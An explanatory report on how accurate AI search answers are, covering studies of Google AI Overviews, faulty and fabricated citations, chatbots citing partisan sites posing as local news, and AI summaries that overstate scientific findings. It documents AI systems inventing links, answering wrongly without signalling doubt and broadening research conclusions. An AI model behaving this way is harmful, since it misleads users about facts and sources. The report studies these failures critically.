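The best-known figures on AI search summaries appeared in *The New York Times* in April 2026. The Miami Herald reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google upgraded AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

The searches came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, each with one accepted answer, that OpenAI created to test language models. One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages that Google linked to, one didn't give the date, one was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years.

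Oumi used software to run each search, capture the AI Overview and collect the passages it linked to. A language model compared the overview's answer with the accepted one. A second model, which Oumi built for the purpose, checked each claim in the overview against the linked passages. An answer is grounded if its linked sources fully support it.

Between the October and February rounds, the share of overviews that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct overviews that were ungrounded rose from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures mean that the share that were both correct and grounded fell from about 54% to 39%.

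Groundedness was a stricter measure than correctness. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, even if other details were wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. It would have counted as correct if the question asked only for his age. Groundedness covered every claim, so one unsupported aside made a correct answer ungrounded.

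Oumi also checked claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, and found that those passages did not support a third of all claims. It concedes that Gemini may have used other parts of those pages, or sources that Google did not show. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims in overviews for trending searches and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. The two studies used different questions as well as different checks, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the gap.

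The number of searches overstates the size of the sample. Oumi assessed an overview only if all its links led to specific passages that the software could find, and it doesn't report how many overviews met this condition. Its check of the second model covered just 25 correct overviews, though it found few mistakes in them.

### Google's reply

A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told *The New York Times* that the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

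The company prefers its own corrected version of SimpleQA, which has about a quarter of the original questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. Three points would change a score of 91% only slightly, but the error rate could then be 6% or 12% instead of 9%, which is a large difference. Mistakes in the benchmark are less likely to explain the improvement between the two rounds, because both used the same questions.

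The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI built SimpleQA only from questions that at least one AI model had failed, which makes errors more likely than on ordinary questions. The 9% error rate could therefore be too high for searches in general. It could still be too low for news, because the answers to SimpleQA questions don't change from day to day, and questions about a rising death toll or a disputed tariff may well be harder.

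### "Tens of millions" of errors an hour

*The New York Times* also reported that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. At a 9% error rate, that would be about 51 million wrong answers an hour. The calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, which is untrue.

Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed that half of searches show an AI overview and estimated about 616 million wrong answers a day, or 26 million an hour. Some evidence suggests a lower share. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, overviews appeared for 13.7% of the 55,393 trending searches studied in March and April 2026. At that share, there would be about seven million wrong answers an hour.

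The calculation also assumes that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. The last column of the table shows the result if they were wrong a third as often, a figure chosen purely for illustration.

| Searches with an AI Overview | Wrong answers an hour if 9% are wrong | If 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 9 million |
| 13.7% | 7 million | 2 million |

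Trending searches are probably not typical. Many concern breaking news, for which Google often withholds overviews. The EBU left AI Overviews out of its audit partly because they didn't appear for most of its core questions. But overviews appeared for 64.7% of the trending searches that were phrased as questions. At an error rate of 9%, errors would exceed ten million an hour if overviews appeared on more than about a fifth of searches, so "tens of millions" is possible but unproven, and "millions" is a much safer estimate.

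None of these totals measures how many people are misled, because some users scroll past the overview and others notice the mistake. The totals also leave out false statements in overviews that answered the main question correctly.

### What would settle the dispute

Whether a missing link is as bad as a wrong date is a matter of judgment that no experiment can settle. A good test could measure how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use and whether those people would have done better without them.

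A study of the error rate that users typically encounter would have to start with the questions people ask, in the same proportions. The broadcasters came close by using audiences' searches, but people also ask chatbots follow-up questions, which depend on the conversation so far. AI companies have records of these conversations, and outside researchers could ask volunteers to share theirs.

Tests should also put the same questions to people using an ordinary search engine and to reporters with limited time. The Decoder notes that the test for *The New York Times*, like most of the others, included no such comparison.

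At least two judges should mark each answer blind, and the researchers should publish how often the judges agreed. Recording wrong facts, omissions and bad links separately would let readers leave out the faults they consider unimportant.

Researchers would need about 1,350 answers from each product to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a difference between error rates of 10% and 7%. The broadcasters had about 680 from each.

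Finally, the researchers should ask each question several times, because Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to identical searches made seconds apart. They should also repeat the whole test every few months, keeping some questions to measure whether the products have improved and replacing others to check whether the improvement extends beyond questions the companies have already seen.

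## Citations and misattribution

AI companies' advice to check an assistant's answers is useful only if the links lead to real, relevant pages and people open them. Even a working link to a page that supports the answer can mislead, because the page may be a poor source.

### Five faults

Some answers cite no source, and how often this happens can depend heavily on the subject. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the 2,848 answers, 252 (8.8%) had no citations. Among health answers, the share was about one in nine. In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Aral, Li and Zuo found that Google's AI Overviews showed sources for 50% of answers about Covid, compared with 92% of other answers.

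Some links that AI assistants cite lead to pages that don't exist. A language model can generate a web address the same way it generates a sentence, so the address may combine a real newspaper's name with a plausible headline. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which Grok 3 answered 200 questions and gave 154 links to error pages.

An AI assistant may cite a real page that does not support its claim. Google's AI search stated that, according to studies, women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. Researchers at the University of Washington, whom Aral and colleagues cite, pointed out that the study had found the higher risk in women who decided against an abortion.

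An assistant can attribute a true statement to the wrong source. Copilot, for example, credited Clair Barnes's claim about forest fires to the broadcaster ZDF. In the Tow Center's test, DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of 200 excerpts from news articles.

An assistant may cite a copy instead of the original report. *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's republished copy of one of the newspaper's articles. Readers lose little from this unless the newspaper has since corrected its own version, but the newspaper loses the visit and the credit. Unofficial copies are riskier because nobody vouches for the text. Perplexity linked to an unofficial copy of a *Texas Tribune* article instead of the original.

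Companies could easily prevent some of these faults. For example, a program can test whether a link opens before the user sees it. Checking whether a page supports a claim is harder because it requires reading both carefully, and finding the original of a copied article may require another search.

### The Tow Center's test

In February 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar tested eight AI search tools (*Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines*, 2025). They picked ten articles at random from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to every tool, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, original publisher, date and web address. They marked each answer by whether it had the right article, publisher and address.

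The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Their results varied widely, partly because some tools declined to answer far more often than others.

| Tool | Result on 200 excerpts |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37% wrong |
| Perplexity Pro | More right answers than the free version, and also more wrong ones |
| ChatGPT Search | 67% wrong (134 excerpts) |
| DeepSeek Search | Wrong source named for 58% (115 excerpts) |
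| Copilot | Declined more often than it answered, so fewer than half wrong |
| Gemini | One completely correct answer |
| Grok 2 | Fewer wrong answers than Grok 3; often linked to a publisher's home page |
| Grok 3 | 94% wrong |

The tools rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT never declined to answer and signalled a lack of confidence in only 15 of its 200 responses. It gave 134 wrong answers, at least 119 of them without a warning. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more excerpts wrong than their free equivalents, mainly because they gave definite answers where the free tools declined.

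Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, but Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar expected a tool without access to an article to decline to answer. Blocking can't account for the worst results. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot's crawler, and ten allowed Gemini's, so Gemini should have been able to find about half of the articles.

Aral and colleagues summarize the test by writing that AI search engines "cite incorrect news sources 60% of the time". That wording suggests that 60% of the citations in ordinary answers are wrong, but the test measured whether the tools could identify the publisher of a pasted excerpt, which few people ask them to do. An assistant usually finds a page first and writes its answer from it, so it should have less trouble naming the page. The test also used only excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of a Google search. It therefore shows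 that the tools failed at something a search engine can do, but it couldn't have shown them outperforming one. Each tool was given each excerpt only once, and a second attempt might have gone differently.

### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the Tow Center's test on newer models. The closest recent work is *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, McGill University, 2026), which examines how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok use Canadian journalism.

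Researchers asked the models about 2,267 news stories with web search switched off. Of the stories published before the models' training ended, the models knew at least something about 74%, and 92% of the answers that showed this knowledge named no source. The missing sources are a less serious fault than they may seem, because a model without search has no page to consult and might well name the wrong newspaper from memory.

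The test with search switched on is more relevant to everyday use. In it, Bridgman and Owen asked the models about 140 Canadian articles from February 2026. The answers linked to at least one Canadian news site 52% of the time, but only 28% named a Canadian outlet in the text. Gemini named one in 2% of its answers and ChatGPT in 54%. When the researchers asked for sources, the share rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude. The models can evidently name their sources, and the researchers call the low default rate a design choice by the companies.

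The other 48% of answers may still have linked to sources, such as foreign news sites or government pages. Bridgman and Owen measured how often answers linked to or mentioned Canadian outlets, whereas the Tow Center measured whether tools identified the right article, so comparing their results can't show whether misattribution has become rarer since 2025.

### Which outlets assistants cite

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) is the largest study of news citations. It covers 366,087 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The citations were collected from March to May 2025 on a website where people compare two models' answers to their own questions, so the questions were real, though the site's users may not be typical.

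Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets, and a few outlets received a large share of those.

| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited site | Reuters (22.8%) | India Times (4.3%) | BBC (3.2%) |
| Share of the 20 most cited sites | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

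Nearly three-quarters or more of each company's news citations went to outlets in the centre, but the citations included far more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets, which Yang describes as a "pronounced liberal bias". The scores for political leaning depend on whether registered Democrats or Republicans share an outlet's articles on Twitter, not on what the articles contain. A system that favoured outlets with high quality ratings could also produce this pattern if few right-leaning outlets have such ratings.

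Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025 and found that Google's AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources than the ordinary search results did, and more sources from the centre and right. AI Overviews also cited more sources with low credibility. In contrast, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that in March and April 2026 the cited sites were more credible than those on the first page of results. Google may have improved its selection of sources in the meantime, but the methods also differed. Aral and colleagues sorted sites into broad classes, while the later study scored them on a continuous scale and used trending searches.

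In that later study, 29.8% of the sites that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results. The researchers also found that the quality of a source had little to do with whether it supported the claim next to it. A link to a respected newspaper is therefore weak evidence that the newspaper reported what the answer states.

The mix of outlets that AI assistants cite can look odd to people who know a country's media. *Revealed* (2026), an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT's top three news sources in Britain were *The Guardian*, Reuters and *The Independent*, and that it drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. This is partly because AI tools leave out publishers that block them, so citation rankings don't show how trustworthy a model rates each outlet.

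In 1,534 comparisons between AI answers that both cited news, Yang found no significant link between which answer users preferred and the quality or political leaning of its news sources. Users did prefer longer answers. Most of the outlets were of high quality, so there were few chances to see how users react to low-quality ones.

### Sources written by AI

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked AI assistants 712 questions, and the answers cited 26,266 different pages. Their software could extract the text of 19,154 of these pages, and they ran each text through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote it. Pangram classed about 16% as likely or highly likely to be AI-written. The share was 27.8% for pages cited by Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

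The 16% figure depends on one detector, Pangram. In the researchers' tests, it correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts in a prepared sample, but missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If AI wrote all of those articles, the true share among cited pages is probably higher than 16%. However, the detector doesn't measure how much a person contributed, so some flagged pages may be the work of people who used AI to polish their own writing.

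AI-written pages can be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were. If a page contains a model's mistake, an assistant may repeat the mistake and cite the page as evidence. Factually, one of the sites with the most flagged pages, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and tells visitors that "Accuracy is hard". Someone who sees a link to Factually in an assistant's answer may believe that a person researched the claim, when the assistant has cited another AI system.

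Most pages flagged as AI-written came from obscure sites. Of the sites in the audit, 59% were cited only once, while government sites and Wikipedia were among the most cited. Blocking a few bad sites would therefore remove little of the AI-written material. Companies would have to assess thousands of small sites, or cite fewer of them and lose some useful specialist sources.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

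Before the US midterm elections, NewsGuard tested how chatbots handle websites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts gave seven chatbots election questions related to 12 such sites, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

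| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

NewsGuard built its questions around these sites, so the 48.2% figure does not show how often chatbots cite them in ordinary election answers. Each chatbot's figure is based on about 24 answers, so small differences in the table mean little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings of news sites inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

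The finding that chatbots almost never disclosed the sites' politics matters more, and it depends less on how NewsGuard chose its questions. For example, *The Alaska Independent* and *The Alaska Navigator* both covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media is behind the *Independent*, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind the *Navigator*. A chatbot that names either publication has cited its source correctly, but readers still don't know who is behind it. They could also mistake *The Alaska Independent* for the *Juneau Independent*, an unrelated local news outlet that reported who was behind the two sites.

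NPR found a similar case a month later. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT was citing such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network's sites in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test. When NPR asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The site had published 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR could not find out who ran it.

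Google's better result suggests that companies can filter out at least some of these sites. A site with 16 stories about one candidate is easy to recognize from its home page, but an assistant that reads a single article may see only an ordinary news story.

Fabricated source material takes little effort to create. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made up ten topics, published pages about them with invented figures, and queried ten AI search platforms for a week. One page reported an average score of 4.18 from a tasting panel of 30 people. Several platforms cited the pages. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the most, and DeepSeek cited none. Manipulation was easy in this test because no genuine pages competed with the fakes, so the results are more relevant to topics with little coverage, such as an obscure local race, than to a presidential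 election.

### How often readers open the links

Figures on how often people open cited links come from usage records, experiments and surveys. Usage records are more reliable than surveys, since survey respondents may overestimate how careful they are.

The Pew Research Center, funded mainly by the nonprofit Pew Charitable Trusts, analysed Americans' Google searches in 2025. Aral and colleagues report its finding that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because they appear more often for questions, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a randomized experiment that avoids this problem. In that experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied.

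Neither figure shows how often people open the links inside a summary. An Ipsos survey in Britain asked about this more directly. It was launched by the AOP, a trade body for online publishers, whose members lose income when readers don't visit their sites. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode. These figures measure what people said they would do, and the true rates could well be lower. In the Reuters Institute's survey, somewhat fewer than half of those who get news from chatbots said they regularly click through.

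Even these figures overstate how much checking people do. Many people who open a link want to read more about the subject and may never compare the page with the answer. Someone who does compare them has to find the relevant sentence, often in a long article, and then do the same for the next claim.

Links can also make people less careful. In a large experiment that Aral and colleagues describe, people trusted AI search results more when the results included references, even if the references were wrong or invented. The effect was stronger among people with less education and those who worked outside technology. The companies' advice to check the links is therefore least likely to protect these groups.

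In Forum AI's May 2026 study, the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). One possible reason is that such answers are longer and make more claims, any of which could be wrong. Forum AI's standards were also strict. It failed 90% of the answers about elections on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government.

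Links are still useful because a few careful readers can use them to find errors that others miss, and journalists and researchers need them to audit the products. Without a link to the abortion study, it would have been much harder to discover that Google's answer had reversed the study's result.

Aral and colleagues propose that companies attach a citation to every significant claim and let readers jump to the passage that supports it. This would make checking faster and expose many unsupported claims. It would not have helped with the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, because a reader who followed the link would have found an article that supported ChatGPT's answer.

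## Overstated scientific findings

A summary of research can mislead even if no sentence in it is plainly false. Researchers limit their conclusions to the people they studied, the dose they gave and the period they measured. A summary that drops those limits overgeneralizes, meaning it states the finding more broadly than the source does. The broadcasters' catalogue lists a similar error in news as "wrong scope". The main evidence on overgeneralization in research summaries comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts.

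### How a summary widens a finding

One of the texts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease.

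That may well be true, but it leaves out the doses, the 26-week duration, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass. A reader could conclude that the drug works for years or works better than other treatments, neither of which the trial's conclusion supports.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. The table illustrates each with made-up wording for the dulaglutide result.

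| Shift | Narrower wording | Broader wording |
|---|---|---|
| From a quantified claim to a generic one | Blood sugar control improved in the trial's participants who took dulaglutide | Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes |
| From past to present tense | Dulaglutide was better than a placebo over 26 weeks | Dulaglutide is better than a placebo over 26 weeks |
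| From description to recommendation | Dulaglutide was better than a placebo over 26 weeks | Doctors should consider dulaglutide for young people with type 2 diabetes |

A generic statement makes a claim about a whole category without giving a quantity. A claim limited to a trial's participants counts as quantified here, even if it contains no number. Stating a result in the present tense implies that it holds in general, rather than only for the sample studied, as the past tense would suggest. A recommendation goes further, because the researchers may have judged their evidence too weak to advise doctors.

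Generic statements are hard to prove false because they contain no number to check. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that people accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. People also accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do. Similarly, "dulaglutide improves blood sugar control" could mean that the drug helps some, most or all patients, so finding a patient it doesn't help would not disprove the statement.

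### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts and 100 full-length medical articles. Half of the abstracts came from four medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and half from journals that cover several sciences, including *Nature* and *Science*. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the articles. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024, and the researchers tested the other six in March 2025.

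Two experts marked each original and each summary as broad if its conclusions contained at least one generic, present-tense or action-guiding claim. A third person, who did not know where the summaries came from, marked 100 of the texts. Agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

The table gives the number of broad texts among the 100 medical abstracts and their summaries. Some models also received a prompt to work step by step or to avoid inaccuracies.

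| Broad conclusions per 100 medical abstracts | Simple request | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
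| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Only 20 of the abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 narrow abstracts and narrowed three of the broad ones. The highest reported rate was 73%, for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt. Since only 80 abstracts were narrow, it broadened nearly all of them.

Claude models did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between these models' summaries and the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts contained. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, and the researchers did call that significantly different from the abstracts. Neither difference would be significant under the stricter threshold in their methods.

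The researchers also concluded that newer models tended to do worse. The counts rose from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and within the Claude family, from 19 to 31 to 40. ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview version, was the exception. One possible cause is training on human ratings, which may reward confident, widely applicable answers over cautious ones.

Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 were already broad, so the models had little left to broaden. With the simple request, the four older models wrote between 83 and 91 broad summaries of them. Almost all the net broadening by these models therefore occurred in medicine, where leading journals prefer the past tense. The six newer models summarized only medical texts, so their high rates don't show how they would handle a paper in *Nature*.

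Peters and Chin-Yee also counted each shift separately for the older models. With the simple request, 13 to 53 of each model's 200 summaries introduced a generic statement, and 10 to 43 moved from past to present tense. Only three to six turned a description into a recommendation, the shift most likely to affect treatment directly. All four models removed recommendations slightly more often than they added them.

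### Comparison with expert summaries

NEJM Journal Watch publishes short expert summaries of medical research for doctors. It had covered all 100 full-length articles, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared its summaries with those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The AI summaries were broader than the expert ones (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

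The researchers describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but the figure is an odds ratio, which divides one set of odds by another. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. In the test on medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o wrote 65 broad summaries and 35 narrow ones, so the odds of a broad one were about 1.86 to 1. For the abstracts themselves, the odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore 7.4, although the summaries were broad only 3.25 times as often as the abstracts.

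Odds and likelihoods differ most when the outcome is common. If 30 of the 100 expert summaries were broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68 of every 100 AI summaries were broad, slightly more than twice as many. The 4.85 figure also combines models with very different results. The researchers' estimates correspond to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo (used through its programming interface), 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

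The comparison favours the human writers in one respect, because NEJM Journal Watch is written by experts for experts. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate and might have done worse. They also didn't assign the models a role, such as a medical expert writing for doctors. The result shows that people can summarize trials without broadening the findings, but not that most people who write about science do so.

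### Asking for accuracy and lowering the temperature

The accuracy prompt, which included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies", nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall. It increased the number of broad conclusions in five of the six models that received it, including from 46 to 87 in DeepSeek, and reduced the number only in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 31 to 24. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall, though it led to more broad conclusions from DeepSeek and fewer from LLaMA 3.3.

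Peters and Chin-Yee compare the prompt's backfiring to the way people think of a pink elephant when told not to. They present this as a guess, and they tested only one wording. A more specific instruction, such as "keep the past tense and describe who took part", might have worked better.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word, while at higher settings it sometimes picks a less probable one. Developers can change the temperature, but most chatbot websites don't let users do so. In the 400 summaries collected at temperature 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, the setting many people assume ChatGPT uses.

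A later study found the opposite on both points. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a finding, for example by turning "may cause" into "causes". The models did this more often at temperature 0, mostly by making findings sound more certain. When the models rewrote findings as news, instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered findings from 64.3% to 41.9%. The two studies used different models, and one measured breadth while the other measured certainty, but neither temperature 0 nor a particular prompt can be relied on to prevent overstatement.

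### Is a broader conclusion a mistake?

Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the summaries' broader claims were justified. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that the study therefore measures how closely a summary follows its source and doesn't show that readers come away with false beliefs. For example, many trials have found that statins reduce cardiovascular events. If a summary of one such trial stated this as a general fact, it would count as an overgeneralization even though it would not misinform readers.

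The researchers accept that broad claims can be justified and even necessary, since the public wants to know what a result means for them. But they argue that a summary should give the text's own conclusions, because its authors may have avoided broader claims for lack of evidence. This argument is convincing when a doctor or student wants to know what one trial found, but less so when someone wants to know whether a drug works, because the wider evidence then matters more than one paper's wording.

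The present tense may also be a matter of style. The researchers' examples range from harmless to serious. In one abstract, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers in adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is" and little else. In another abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a slightly lower risk of type 2 diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which turns a statistical association into a cause. The researchers coded both summaries as broad, so the rates don't show how many summaries were seriously misleading.

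Peters told Live Science that broader wording may look harmless, or like an improvement, to a reader who hasn't noticed the change in meaning (*AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*). ChatGPT-4o's sentence about diabetes may look that way, but DeepSeek's sentence about surgery hardly does.

Grawitch also considers abstracts an unfairly cautious standard, because readers expect a summary to interpret a study, as the study's own discussion section does. But abstracts are sometimes less cautious than discussions. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate the strength of claims in eight journals. In six of them, the model rated the main claim as weaker in the discussion than in the abstract.

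### Tests on newer models

AI companies have since released successors to the models tested in the 2025 study. Grawitch used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize the study itself, and found that the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. Grawitch acknowledges that testing one article is not enough to show that the problem is gone. Nobody seems to have repeated the full study on models from 2026, but two larger tests measured closely related errors.

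Belem and colleagues asked models to rewrite 397 findings, each a single sentence from a scientific paper, in the style of *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. People often disagreed about such pairs, but the model's judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical person's were. The table gives the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies.

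| Findings rewritten as news | Made more certain | Made less certain | Changed in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 69.5% |

GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them, so not every new model overstates research. Asking for a newspaper's style may also make the wording more confident. In a task closer to ordinary use, five other models summarized 500 whole abstracts. They made 11% to 23% of the claims more certain, at least three times as many as they made less certain. The researchers had not yet checked their method for whole documents against human judgments, and they call these results initial evidence.

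*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied reports that AI systems write after reading many sources. One report concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than another. The paper on the favoured method had found that people preferred that method's images, but it also included a benchmark on which the rival scored higher. The evidence was therefore more mixed than the report suggested.

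The researchers used language models to extract each report's main conclusions, search the cited documents for evidence for and against each one, and score how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. The table covers the largest of their four sets of questions.

| System | Conclusions materially stronger or broader than the evidence | Severely so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
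| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Every system overstated more than a quarter of its conclusions, though severe cases were rare except in Gemini's reports. The method may be strict, since a search for objections will often find qualifications that a fair summary could omit. Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that systems overstate less when they read their sources in full. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Luna had one of the lowest rates of overstatement despite opening only 19% of the pages it cited.

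These tests also call into question the 2025 study's advice to use Claude for summarizing science. Claude models did better than Gemini models but worse than OpenAI models in both 2026 tests. The tasks differed from those in 2025, so the change in ranking doesn't necessarily mean Claude has become worse at summarizing a single abstract.

### How people and chatbots read generic statements

Broader wording does harm only if readers interpret it more broadly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generics in science communication* with 432 people. Of these, 192 had at most an undergraduate degree and 240 had a higher degree, most of whom worked in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

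The participants read one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, each in a generic form, a past tense form, or a hedged form with "might" or "the study suggests". They rated each conclusion on five-point scales for how widely it applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

Wording modestly affected how widely participants thought conclusions applied. On average, they rated past tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generic ones, and hedged conclusions 0.30 points lower. They also found past tense conclusions very slightly more credible, so using the past tense need not reduce readers' trust.

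Experts and chatbots differed from laypeople in opposite directions. The table gives their ratings of generic conclusions relative to those of laypeople.

| Difference from laypeople, in points | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk" may expect readers to supply limits that many of them don't think of. Peters and colleagues suggest that chatbots may use such generic statements so often because the models treat them as highly credible.

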